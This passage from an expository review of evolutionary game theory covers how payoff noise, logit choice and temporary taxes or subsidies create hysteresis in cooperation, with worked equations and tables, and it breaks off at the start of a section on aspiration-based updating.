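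Three features of this model prevent K from cancelling. The replacement probability depends on the results of one group, so the equation averages a curved function over possible groups, as in the two-player example. The rule also compares total payoffs, which favours whichever type has more members in the group. Finally, in a group of defectors both totals are zero, so half of the replacements are cooperators even if the population contains none. This acts like a strong mutation towards cooperation, so full defection is not a steady state.

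The last two features are specific to Zhang and Tang's replacement rule and may not appear when players copy one another individually. The averaging effect, however, arises whenever players judge strategies by a small sample of results.

### Shocks that affect everyone at once

In the fluctuating environment of Wang and colleagues, where a single random shock changes everybody's payoffs in each time step, one player becomes the role model with probability proportional to exp(s × payoff), and a randomly chosen player copies that person. The selection strength s plays the part of 1/θ. When s is small, the mean-field equation is

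dx/dt = s x(1 - x)[D(x) + (1/2 - x)V(x)]

where V(x) is s times the variance of the shocks to the payoff advantage. The new term favours whichever strategy is rarer, even though the shocks average to zero.

Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of the population cooperates and that the two strategies earn the same on average. A good shock for cooperators makes their fitness e ≈ 2.72 times that of defectors, and an equally likely bad shock divides it by the same factor. The role model is then a cooperator with probability 23 per cent after a good shock and 4 per cent after a bad one. The average is nearly 14 per cent, which is more than the cooperators' 10 per cent share. A rare strategy gains more from a good shock than it loses from a bad one of the same size. When cooperators are the majority, noise favours defectors for the same reason.

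Without shocks, a two-strategy game has four possible outcomes. With them, the equation can have up to three steady states between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues find seven:

| Stable states | Possible without shocks? | Possible with shocks? |
|---|---|---|
| Full defection only | yes | yes |
| Full cooperation only | yes | yes |
| One mixture only | yes | yes |
| Full defection and full cooperation | yes | yes |
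| Full defection and a mixture | no | yes |
| Full cooperation and a mixture | no | yes |
| Two different mixtures | no | yes |

An eighth pattern, with both ends and a mixture all stable, cannot occur because it would require the coefficient of x⁵ in the equation to be negative, and that coefficient is a square multiplied by s.

One of their games shows how noise can cause a jump. It is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = -1, T = 8 and P = 0, so D(x) = -(1 + 6x). The shocks are proportional to the payoffs, with strength k, which makes V equal to k²D². The equation becomes

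dx/dt = s x(1 - x)D(x)[1 + k²(1/2 - x)D(x)]

Since D is always negative, cooperation grows only where the square bracket is negative too, which requires

k²(1/2 - x)(1 + 6x) > 1

The product (1/2 - x)(1 + 6x) has its maximum, 2/3, at x = 1/6. If k² is below 3/2, cooperation shrinks everywhere. At k = √1.5, or about 1.22, a stable mixture and an unstable steady state appear together at x = 1/6, which is a fold. For larger k the two states are at

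x = [1 ± √(4 - 6/k²)]/6

The upper one is stable, and the lower one separates the upper one's basin from that of full defection. The lower one reaches x = 0 at k = √2 (about 1.41), where full defection loses stability.

| Noise k | Stable states | Border between basins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | none |
| 1.3 | 0 and 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.43 | none |
| very large | approaches 0.50 | none |

Cooperation therefore also shows hysteresis as the noise strength k changes. If k rises slowly from zero, a population of defectors with an occasional cooperator stays near x = 0 until k reaches 1.41, then jumps to x = 1/3. If k then falls, x declines gradually to 1/6 at k = 1.22, where it collapses to zero.

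Wang and colleagues simulated this game with 10,000 players and s = 0.1, starting from several shares of cooperators. As the noise increased, the outcomes passed through the three regimes the equation predicts: defection from every start, then defection or a mixture depending on the start, and finally the mixture from every start. The equation assumes weak selection, but they found that under stronger selection the number of steady states stayed the same and their positions moved little.

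The shocks needed at this selection strength are very large. With s = 0.1 and k = 1.41, the standard deviation of each payoff is about 4.5 times its mean. The shocks multiply all four payoffs by the same factor, which is negative in about 41 per cent of time steps. Cooperators then earn more than defectors, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only on average. Wang and colleagues note that when selection is strong, shocks about as large as the payoffs are enough.

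A jump also requires suitable payoffs. In the donation game, where D is always -c, shocks proportional to the payoffs produce a stable mixture at x = 1/2 - 1/(k²c) once k exceeds √(2/c). As k increases past this threshold, cooperation rises smoothly from zero, with no fold or hysteresis. In any prisoner's dilemma with a large population, the share of cooperators in the mixture stays below one half, because the new term favours them only while they are the minority.

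The results also depend on how long each shock lasts. Wang and colleagues find similar outcomes when successive shocks are correlated, provided that the environment changes much faster than the population. When the environment changes much more slowly, the population has time to adapt to each environment. In a prisoner's dilemma with proportional shocks, the population then spends most of its time near full defection or near full cooperation. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to a game in which cooperators restore a shared resource and defectors deplete it.

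### Why shocks have no effect under pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues find that the effect disappears when players follow the Fermi rule. They show this in a coordination game with R = 2, S = 1, T = 0 and P = 2, using 20,000 players, s = 0.1 and k = 2.5. Under the role-model rule, the equation gives two stable mixtures, with about 17 and 66 per cent cooperation. Two related rules that also choose role models in proportion to fitness give the same mixtures. Under the Fermi rule, the population ends in full cooperation or full defection, as it does without shocks.

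The rules respond differently because they depend on different quantities. In the role-model rule, a strategy's chance of supplying the role model depends on its share of the population's total fitness. A shock changes that total, so good and bad shocks have unequal effects when one strategy is rare. Under the Fermi rule, a player compares only two payoffs, and the net flow is x(1 - x) tanh(gap/2θ). Reversing the sign of the gap exactly reverses the flow, so with 10 per cent cooperators, a shock that raises their fitness 2.72-fold moves x up as far as the opposite shock moves it down.

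Wang and colleagues prove the result for weak selection by showing that the second-order terms, which produce the extra term in their equation, are zero under pairwise comparison. For symmetrical shocks, the result holds at any strength of selection. If D is positive, a favourable shock always pushes x up more than the opposite shock pushes it down, so x rises on average, and the reverse holds if D is negative.

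Lopsided shocks can still matter when noise in copying is low. Suppose cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, but cooperators are ahead by 0.1 in nine steps out of ten and behind by 0.9 in the tenth. With θ = 0.1, the average of tanh is about +0.32, so cooperation spreads. The frequent small leads outweigh the rare large deficit because the Fermi rule responds only weakly to further increases in a gap that is already large.

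With constant payoffs, the role-model rule and the Fermi rule have the same steady states and basins of attraction, so observing where a population settles cannot distinguish them, but their predictions differ when payoffs fluctuate. Laboratory data on individual choices do not easily show which rule people use. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* fitted three rules to players' decisions, including the Fermi rule with occasional random choices. Players' actions matched those of their most successful neighbour about 75 per cent of the time. But defection was almost always the most successful strategy, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying the best neighbour.

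## What does noise do when players choose by expected payoff?

When players choose by expected payoff, noise changes where the population ends up. It narrows the range of payoffs for which either cooperation or defection can last, and above a certain level it removes the sudden jumps between them. Errors in copying, by contrast, change only how fast the population moves, unless another factor, such as mutation, is also present.

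### Logit choice

Players who choose by expected payoff do not look at any other individual. Under the rule known as logit choice, a revising player cooperates with the probability given by the standard formula for errors, 1/(1 + exp(-D(x)/θ)). If players revise once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(-D(x)/θ)) - x

The first term is the inflow of revising players who pick cooperation, and the second is the outflow of cooperators who are revising.

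The factor x(1 - x) of the copying equation is missing here, because a player can choose a strategy that nobody is using. In the running example at h = 0 and θ = 0.125, about 1.8 per cent of revising players cooperate even if the whole population defects. Full defection is therefore not a steady state, and cooperation can reappear without mutation.

Economists reached the same steady states from another direction. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that players make errors and expect others to make them too. A quantal response equilibrium is a state in which these expectations are correct. For two strategies and logit errors, that means

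x = 1/(1 + exp(-D(x)/θ))

which is the condition for dx/dt = 0. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, obtain the formula by adding a random disturbance to each payoff and letting the player pick the larger total. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones. The equilibrium condition can have several solutions, and it takes the equation for dx/dt to show which of them a population will reach.

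As noise vanishes, the stable states under the logit rule approach those under copying. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024) prove in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* that the logit steady states approach the Nash equilibria, where nobody would gain by switching. The logit rule has no counterpart to the unstable steady states that exist under copying only because a strategy is absent, such as full defection in a harmony game.

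### Where the folds lie

Rearranging the steady-state condition gives

D(x) = θ ln(x/(1 - x))

The left side is a straight line with slope a = R - S - T + P. The right side is a curve with slope θ/(x(1 - x)), steep near 0 and 1 and flattest at x = 1/2, where its slope is 4θ. Two steady states merge where the line touches the curve without crossing it, so that the slopes are equal:

x(1 - x) = θ/a

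Since x(1 - x) is never more than 1/4, folds exist only if θ is below a/4. They then lie at

x = [1 ± √(1 - 4θ/a)]/2

In the running example a = 1, so the limit is θ = 0.25. Putting the two fold values of x into h = θ ln(x/(1 - x)) - x + 1/2 gives the ends of the bistable range:

| Noise θ | Bistable range of h | Cooperation just before and after the upward jump |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | -0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 100% |
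| 0.01 | -0.444 to 0.444 | 1% to nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | -0.303 to 0.303 | 5% to nearly 100% |
| 0.125 | -0.133 to 0.133 | 15% to 99% |
| 0.2 | -0.031 to 0.031 | 28% to 89% |
| 0.25 or more | none | no jump |

As θ approaches zero, the range slowly approaches that of the replicator equation. For small θ its upper end is close to 1/2 - θ(1 + ln(1/θ)), so noise of 0.01 removes more than a tenth of the range. Under copying with 5 per cent mutation, the bistable range persists up to much higher noise, closing only at θ = 2.375.

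A little noise has such a large effect because players who cooperate by mistake make cooperation less disadvantageous for others, which leads more players to cooperate. Suppose that everyone defects, θ = 0.05 and h = 0.31. A cooperator would earn 0.19 less than a defector, but about 2.2 per cent of revising players cooperate. Once 2.2 per cent of the population cooperates, the disadvantage falls to 0.168 and 3.4 per cent of revising players cooperate. When 3.4 per cent of the population cooperates, 4.2 per cent of revising players do, and cooperation keeps rising until nearly everyone cooperates. At h = 0.29, cooperation stops rising at about 2.3 per cent.

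*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) uses the same equation to model conversations in which two people each choose between repairing a misunderstanding and withdrawing. An attempt at repair is worthwhile only if the other person joins in. This is a stag hunt with logit choice, and it yields the same fold formulas. Litchiowong checked the thresholds by iterating the equation. In one case the ratio of a to θ is 8, as in the running example at θ = 0.125, and after rescaling the payoffs the thresholds match the ±0.133 in the table.

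### The cusp

On a chart with h on the horizontal axis and θ on the vertical axis, the two folds trace lines that start at h = -0.5 and h = 0.5 and meet at the cusp, where h = 0 and θ = 0.25. There are three steady states between the lines, two of them stable, and one steady state outside them.

The folds meet in a sharp point. Write y = x - 1/2 and e = 1 - 4θ, which measures how far the noise is below its critical level. When y and e are both small, the steady-state condition is approximately

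h + e y - (4/3)y³ = 0

and the folds lie at h ≈ ± e^(3/2)/3. Halving the distance to the critical noise level therefore cuts the width of the bistable range by a factor of almost three. Apart from scaling, this is the cubic equation that defines the cusp in catastrophe theory. Harré (2018), in *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets*, uses the cubic to describe market collapses and connects it with quantal response equilibria and with economic models in which people care about conforming.

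A population can move from one state to another in two ways. If noise θ is below 0.25, changing h across a fold line makes cooperation jump. Cooperation instead changes smoothly if noise first rises above 0.25, h then changes while there is only one steady state, and noise falls again afterwards. This second path goes around the tip of the cusp.

Near the tip, however, smooth change can be very steep. At θ = 0.26 there is no fold, yet raising h from -0.01 to 0.01 lifts cooperation from about 36 to about 64 per cent. In an experiment with a few widely spaced values of h, this rise would be indistinguishable from a jump.

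### Which state survives as noise rises

The effect of raising noise while the payoffs stay fixed depends on whether h is exactly zero:

| Noise θ | Stable states at h = 0 | Stable states at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.007 and 0.993 | 0.012 and 0.996 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.20 and 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.24 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

At h = 0, the two states move together and merge at one half when θ reaches 0.25. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, and cooperation changes without a jump. At h = 0.05, the mostly defecting state meets the unstable state at θ ≈ 0.182 and both vanish. A population in that state jumps from 24 to 93 per cent cooperation, and lowering the noise again does not bring it back. In a population that was already cooperating, cooperation declines gradually towards one half. At h = -0.05, the mostly cooperating state vanishes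 instead, and a mostly defecting population moves gradually towards one half.

Gavin and colleagues prove that every stag hunt has one critical noise level, with three steady states below it and one above it. The three states merge into one, in a pitchfork, only when R - T = P - S. In every other stag hunt the change is a fold, although their abstract describes it as a pitchfork.

The state that survives is the risk-dominant one. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) credits this concept to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a stag hunt, cooperation is risk dominant if

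R - T > P - S

so that a player loses more by wrongly defecting against a cooperator than by wrongly cooperating with a defector. Rearranged, the condition is R + S > T + P, which means that cooperating is the better reply to a partner who tosses a coin. It is also equivalent to D(1/2) > 0, and so to cooperation having the larger basin of attraction under copying.

Risk dominance decides the outcome because D(1/2) does not depend on noise. Suppose D(1/2) is positive. When exactly half the population cooperates, more than half of revising players choose cooperation, however large θ is. The share of cooperators therefore cannot fall from above one half to below it, and there is always a stable state above one half. There is only one because, above one half, the inflow into cooperation rises ever more slowly as x grows and equals the outflow at only one value of x. Any other steady states lie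 below one half, and those are the two that vanish together.

Risk dominance can conflict with the players' common interest. In Skyrms's stag hunt, R - T is 1 and P - S is 3, so hunting hare is risk dominant, although everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. As the noise θ rises, the stag-hunting state disappears at θ ≈ 0.28, when 92 per cent of the population is still hunting stag, and almost everyone switches to hare. Since a = 4, the limit θ < a/4 would allow bistability up to θ = 1, but that limit is exact only when neither state is risk dominant.

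Goeree and colleagues discuss a game in which two people each choose high or low effort, and the lower effort determines the benefit. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.4 per unit of effort, the payoff advantage of high effort is x - 0.4, the same as in the running example at h = 0.1. High effort is risk dominant at this cost, so the low-effort state disappears, at θ ≈ 0.145. Their statement that enough noise can remove the high-effort state is correct for costs above 0.5.

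McKelvey and Palfrey use the same idea to choose among Nash equilibria. They start from very high noise, where the only equilibrium is an even mixture, and follow that equilibrium as the noise falls to zero. In almost every game the path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt within one population it leads to the risk-dominant state, because the share of players using each strategy never crosses one half along the path. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, show that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the selection in two-strategy coordination games is the same for logit and for other kinds of noise that treat all players alike and all strategies alike.

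Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, find that the path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two players' payoffs may differ. Attitudes to risk can matter even when all players have the same payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that, in large finite populations with very little noise, the population's long-run choice switches at a threshold level of risk sensitivity if one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other is safer. If the same equilibrium has the higher payoff and is safer, the population settles there whatever the players' attitude to risk.

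### Games with one steady state

Gavin and colleagues prove that prisoner's dilemmas, harmony games and snowdrift games have a single steady state at every positive level of noise. In a snowdrift game, a is negative, so the inflow into cooperation falls as x rises and can match the rising outflow only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, a may be positive, but D(x) is negative for every x, so cooperation is always the less likely choice and the steady state lies below one half.

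Changes in payoffs therefore have smooth effects within these games. The contrast with copying is clearest in the donation game with a bonus, where copying makes the outcome switch abruptly at h = c. Under logit choice, the steady state is

x = 1/(1 + exp(-(h - c)/θ))

With c = 1 and θ = 0.1, cooperation rises gradually from 27 per cent at h = 0.9 to 73 per cent at h = 1.1.

Noise also pulls the mixture in a snowdrift game towards one half. Goeree and colleagues compare these predictions with two experiments in which players met random partners:

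| Experiment | R, S, T, P | Prediction without noise | Logit prediction at θ = 2.5 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1996) | 8, 0, 10, 3.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Battle of the sexes (1989) | 0, 2, 6, 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The battle of the sexes has the payoff differences of a snowdrift game. The fit to the prisoner's dilemma alone is weak evidence, since a suitable choice of θ will reproduce any cooperation rate below one half. The fit of one θ to both games is stronger evidence, although Goeree and colleagues caution that there is no general reason to expect the same θ across different subjects and payment schemes.

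### Players who look ahead

Logit players respond only to the present population. *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa, 2026) studies players who also anticipate the future. Each player holds one of two opinions and controls how often they switch. Players incur a cost proportional to a constant J for disagreeing with the majority, and a cost proportional to a temperature 1/β for controlling their switching instead of letting it happen at random. They minimise their total future costs, discounted at a rate r, and in equilibrium they correctly foresee how the population will change.

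The transition is continuous here too. At high temperature the population splits evenly between the opinions. When β rises above 2(r + 2)/J, the even split becomes unstable and a majority forms, which grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the threshold. The threshold rises with r, so when players care less about the future, a majority forms only at a lower temperature. The logit model at h = 0 follows the same square-root law as θ falls below 0.25.

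Populations in both models also settle more slowly near the transition. Hiura and colleagues find that the settling time grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold. In the running example at h = 0, a small disturbance from the even mixture takes 2 units of time to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) at θ = 0.5 and 26 units at θ = 0.26.

The square-root law depends on how the model measures the cost of control. An earlier model by Höfer and Soner, with a quadratic cost, has the same threshold when the random switching rates match, but its majority grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The two opinions are symmetric in both models, as they are in the running example at h = 0, so neither model shows whether foresight would change the jumps that occur when one option has an advantage.

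## If payoffs are changed and then restored, does cooperation return?

Restoring the old payoffs brings cooperation back only if the population stayed in the same basin of attraction while the payoffs were different. If it crossed into the other basin, it stays there. A loss of cooperation can therefore outlast its cause, and so can the gain from a temporary subsidy or tax.

### A slow sweep down and back up

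Suppose the bonus h in the running example slowly falls from 0.6 to -0.6 and then rises back. Players copy one another by the Fermi rule with θ = 0.1, but in one revision in a thousand a player picks a strategy at random, so neither strategy dies out. Nearly everyone cooperates until h reaches about -0.48, where the cooperative state vanishes in a fold and cooperation collapses. On the way back, nearly everyone defects until h reaches about +0.48.

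Under logit choice the result depends on the noise. At θ = 0.125 the jumps come at the folds worked out earlier, h = -0.133 and h = +0.133. Above θ = 0.25 there are no folds, and cooperation retraces its path. The table gives the percentage of cooperators at each stage, to the nearest whole number:

| Bonus h | Copying, h falling | Copying, h rising | Logit θ = 0.125, h falling | Logit θ = 0.125, h rising | Logit θ = 0.3, both ways |
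|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 6 | 78 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 50 |
| -0.1 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 22 |
| -0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| -0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Cooperation recovers fully if a sweep turns back before the fold. It can also recover after a brief sweep slightly past the fold, because the population moves slowly near where its steady state used to be. For example, if h drops suddenly from 0 to -0.15 under logit choice at θ = 0.125, cooperation takes about 11 units of time to fall below one half, the border between the basins at h = 0. If h returns to 0 before then, cooperation recovers fully.

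### Why T can destroy cooperation but not restore it

The bonus h changes both R - T and S - P, but the temptation T affects only R - T. Raising T above R makes full cooperation unstable, while full defection stays stable at any T as long as S < P. A lone cooperator among defectors earns S and the defectors almost always earn P, so lowering T does not help it.

Lowering T shrinks the basin of defection. With the other payoffs of the running example at h = 0, the border is x* = 0.5/(1.5 - T), which is 0.5 at T = 0.5 and 0.2 at T = -1. The border never reaches zero, so cooperation still needs a random disturbance to cross it, as Helbing and Lozano note. With the small mutation rate used above, T would have to fall to about -460 before mutants alone restored cooperation.

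Logit players make more mistakes when θ = 0.125, so it is easier to bring them back to cooperation. Cooperation collapses when T rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and returns when T falls to about -1.14. The loss is reversible in principle, but the fall in T has to be more than ten times as large as the rise that caused the collapse.

The same asymmetry appears in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026), a model of truces between enemy soldiers whose commanders press them to fight. A truce can last only while the pressure is smaller than a soldier's gain from keeping the truce with an enemy who also keeps it. Above that threshold only fighting is stable, so a small increase in pressure near it can end a universal truce. Fighting is also stable below the threshold, even with no pressure, so removing the pressure does not bring the truce back.

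### Temporary subsidies

Hysteresis also means that a temporary policy can have a permanent benefit. In the running example at h = 0, a population with 1 per cent cooperators moves towards full defection under the replicator equation. A bonus of 0.7 makes cooperation the better choice for everyone. After about 15 units of time, more than half the population cooperates, and the bonus can end without cooperation collapsing. If the bonus ends after 14 units, cooperation has reached only about 34 per cent and dies out.

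A bonus of 0.4 would fail however long it lasted, because the border would be at 10 per cent. *Changing the Game* (2026) makes the same point about a game in which two players each choose between an old action and a new one, and both would be better off with the new one. If a subsidy is so small that each player still does better with the old action when the other chooses it, both choosing the old action remains an equilibrium, and inertia keeps them there. Removing the old action altogether can also move them out of this equilibrium, provided that the remaining game has one clear and efficient equilibrium.

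### Temporary taxes that work like noise

A flat tax on payoffs can also move a population from one state to another, even though it doesn't change which strategy pays better. Under logit choice only the ratio D(x)/θ matters, so a tax that takes half of every payoff has the same effect as doubling θ. If θ = 0.125, h = 0.05 and nearly everyone defects, a tax of one third raises the effective noise to 0.1875, just above the level at which the defecting state vanishes. Cooperation jumps and stays high after the tax ends. At h = -0.05, the same temporary tax would make cooperation collapse in a population that mostly cooperates, and it would stay low after the tax ended.

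Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, worked out this idea for two players with separate tax rates. One of their games is the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Gradually raising the tax rates and then removing them moves the players from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for both. On the path they highlight, one player gains throughout and the other loses at first, so they suggest compensating the player who loses with a bond that both repay at the end. When they reverse the signs of the payoffs, they find paths on which every small tax change benefits both players.

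They also compare ways of choosing the path. Players always do worse when they adjust their own rates independently than when a regulator maximises the sum of payoffs or when they bargain over each step. Bargaining gives better results than the regulator when near-term payoffs count heavily.

The argument assumes that taxes change very slowly and that play always moves to the nearest equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues do not model how the players get there. They also warn that a small outside disturbance can push a population near a fold out of the good equilibrium, and that slowly restoring the original conditions would not bring it back. For this reason they suggest that a society might do better to stay away from folds, even if that lowers total payoff somewhat.

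Another assumption is that each player's noise is a fixed trait, measured in units of payoff. If people attended to small stakes as closely as to large ones, θ would shrink along with the taxed payoffs and the tax would not affect choices.

### When temporary noise leads to the wrong equilibrium

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, replace the nearest-equilibrium assumption with a learning rule called Q-learning. Each player keeps a running estimate of what each option earns and chooses by the logit formula, with a temperature that sets how often the player explores the option that looks worse. Yang and colleagues prove that play in any two-player, two-option game settles at a steady state whenever both players' temperatures are positive.

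In Yang and colleagues' main example, two learners earn nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, the first learner earns 10 and the second earns 2; if both choose the second, they earn 5 and 4. The temperatures start at 1 for the first learner and 2 for the second, and the first learner picks the first option 5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues raise the first learner's temperature until only one steady state remains, then lower it back to 1. The first learner now picks the first option 99.7 per cent of the time.

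They express the temperatures as tax rates. If both temperatures would be 1 without tax, the second learner pays a constant 50 per cent, while the first learner's rate rises from zero to 80 per cent and then returns to zero. Their equations imply that the old steady state vanishes when the first learner's temperature reaches about 1.51, so a peak rate of just over 34 per cent would move the learners out of that state if it lasted long enough.

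The two learners' combined payoff rises from about 7.4 to about 8.7, but the second learner's falls from about 3.3 to about 1.5. Unlike in the example of Wolpert and colleagues, one player ends up worse off.

After the cycle, the first learner favours the first option if the second learner's temperature is above about 1.44, and the second option if it is below. A designer can therefore steer the learners to either equilibrium by choosing this temperature.

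That freedom disappears when both learners would lose more by leaving one equilibrium than by leaving the other. Yang and colleagues prove that their method then cannot lead the learners to the second equilibrium, even if it is better for them overall. This is the case in a stag hunt where hunting hare is risk dominant.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study a stag hunt in which two learners earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that learner earns nothing and the other earns 2. If even one learner explores enough for a while, both end up hunting hare after exploration stops, and their payoffs fall from 3 to 1.5. In the battle of the sexes, the outcome depends on when and how intensely each learner explores. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that temporary exploration can cause an arbitrarily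 large permanent gain or loss in suitably chosen games.

Unlike a period of noise, a large enough temporary bonus can lead a stag hunt population to cooperation even when defection is risk dominant, because the bonus changes which strategy has the higher payoff.

### Prisoner's dilemmas, with and without a network

A well-mixed prisoner's dilemma has no hysteresis loop, because it has only one stable state under copying or logit choice. Changing the payoffs until it becomes a harmony game and then restoring them need not produce a loop either. In the donation game with a bonus for cooperating, and with a few mutants, cooperation rises and falls at the same point, where the bonus h equals the cost of cooperating c.

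Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, found loops when players are connected in a network. They simulated 120,000 players who each play only with their neighbours and may copy a random neighbour who earned more. The payoffs are R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1, a borderline prisoner's dilemma. They started with about half the players cooperating, changed T in small steps, and let the population settle after each step.

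Whether a loop appeared depended on how far T was swept. On random networks where the number of neighbours varies around an average, cooperation retraced its path if the sweep turned back at intermediate levels. When T went far enough to bring cooperation within about 0.2 per cent of zero or of 100 per cent, every network showed a loop except those in which all players have the same number of neighbours, which never showed one.

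Clusters of permanent cooperators explain the difference. Near full cooperation, one giant cluster spans the network and resists defectors until T reaches about 1.16. It then breaks up, and by T = 1.8 only one small cluster is left. When T falls again, this cluster is too small to benefit from bursts of cooperation nearby, and it grows little until T falls to about 1.6. Reversing the increase in T earlier leaves more of the clusters in place.

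At first, only about 5 per cent of 5,000 networks with a few very well-connected hubs showed a strong hysteresis loop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspected that the other sweeps had not come close enough to the extremes. They reran the simulations with a rule that kept a few players of each type alive, so that the sweeps could go further. All the networks then showed strong hysteresis. Reversibility over a limited range of payoffs is therefore weak evidence of reversibility over a wider range.

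Punishment can also make cooperation depend on past payoffs. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) reports simulations of a public goods game in which the multiplier on contributions slowly rises and then falls. Averaged over 100 runs, cooperation at a given multiplier differs between the rise and the fall when cooperators can punish defectors, but is almost the same when they cannot.

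### How fast the payoffs change

The loops described so far assume that payoffs change slowly enough for the population to keep up. In a faster sweep the jump comes after the fold, because the population needs time to leave the place where its steady state vanished. Kundu, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent*, derive the size of the delay. Close to a fold, with z the distance from it in x and r the speed of the sweep, the equation has the form

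dz/dt = rt + bz²

where b is a constant and t = 0 is the moment the parameter passes the fold. The terms balance when t is proportional to r^(-1/3), and by then the parameter has moved past the fold by an amount proportional to r^(2/3). A sweep eight times as fast overshoots four times as far. Under logit choice at θ = 0.125, if h rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the upward jump comes at about 0.15 instead of 0.133.

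Slowing the sweep does not remove the delay if players only copy and there are no mutants. Suppose 1 per cent of the population cooperates at h = 0, and h then rises steadily. The share of cooperators shrinks until h = 0.5 and then grows, but the growth must first make up for the earlier losses. The share returns to 1 per cent only at about h = 1, however slow the sweep. With h rising by 0.001 per unit of time, the share would fall below 10^-50 at its lowest. In any real population the last cooperator would disappear long before that, and no bonus could then bring cooperation back.

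Chance has the opposite effect, because it can push a population over the border before the fold. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, study a bistable equation with a parameter that swings back and forth and continual random shocks to the state. Weak shocks barely change the size of the loop. When the shock strength σ exceeds a threshold, which is lower for slower sweeps, the jump comes early by an amount that grows as σ^(4/3), and the loop shrinks. In a finite population σ falls as 1/√N, so this scaling implies that the jump comes early by only a quarter as much in a population eight times as large.

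In an experiment on a thin film of a nickel compound that switches between conducting and insulating as its temperature changes, the delay grew with the sweep speed r roughly as r^(1/3) instead of r^(2/3). Simulations by Kundu and colleagues help explain the difference. Adding random shocks to their equation lowered the exponent from about 2/3 to as little as 0.2. Theory that leaves out noise may therefore give the wrong exponent for a real sweep.

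The loop closes if the sweep takes much longer than a finite population stays in a metastable state, because the population then has time at each value of h to find the state in which it spends most of its time, whatever its history. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* recounts Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result that this state is the risk-dominant one when mistakes are rare. It also describes models in which the favoured state depends on the number of players. In the running example, the two states are mirror images at h = 0, so under logit choice cooperation would switch there whether h is rising or falling.

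Attitudes to risk can move that point. In the model of *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, players value an uncertain payoff X at (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], where E is the average over possible partners and a negative β means they dislike risk. With β = -1 and rare random mistakes, a large population playing the running example would switch at about h = 0.23 instead of 0. The loop would still close, but cooperation would need a larger bonus to be the long-run outcome.

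## What happens when players judge their payoff against an aspiration?

Players who judge their payoff against an aspiration keep any strategy whose payoff meets it, even if the other strategy would give a higher payoff. Cooperation can therefore survive where copying would eliminate it, and a population can have more than two possible end states. As the aspiration rises, cooperation can collapse, recover gradually or jump to nearly 100 per cent.

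### The switching rule

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues give every player in a large well-mixed population the same aspiration m, the payoff that counts as good enough. It can be negative, for players who tolerate small losses. Each player meets everyone else and compares their average payoff with m. They then switch to the other strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(s/θ)), where s measures satisfaction:

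s_C = [Rx + S(1 - x) - m] / max(|R - m|, |S - m|) for cooperators

s_D = [Tx + P(1 - x) - m] / max(|T - m|, |P - m|) for defectors

The top line is the gap between the average payoff and the aspiration. Dividing by the largest possible gap for that strategy keeps s between -1 and 1. A player who earns exactly m switches half the time. If each player reconsiders once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is

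dx/dt = (1 - x)/(1 + exp(s_D/θ)) - x/(1 + exp(s_C/θ))

As under logit choice, players can take up a strategy that nobody else is using.

Four payoffs and an aspiration make five numbers, but only two combinations of them and two signs affect the outcome:

σ = (S - m)/|R - m| and τ = (T - m)/|P - m|

The case depends on the signs of R - m and P - m, where m is the aspiration. In case I, R and P both exceed m, so two players who choose the same strategy are both satisfied. In case II only R exceeds m, and in case III neither does. If only P exceeds m, swapping the names of the strategies gives case II. Raising the aspiration therefore has the same effect as a suitable change in payoffs.

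### Four kinds of end state without noise

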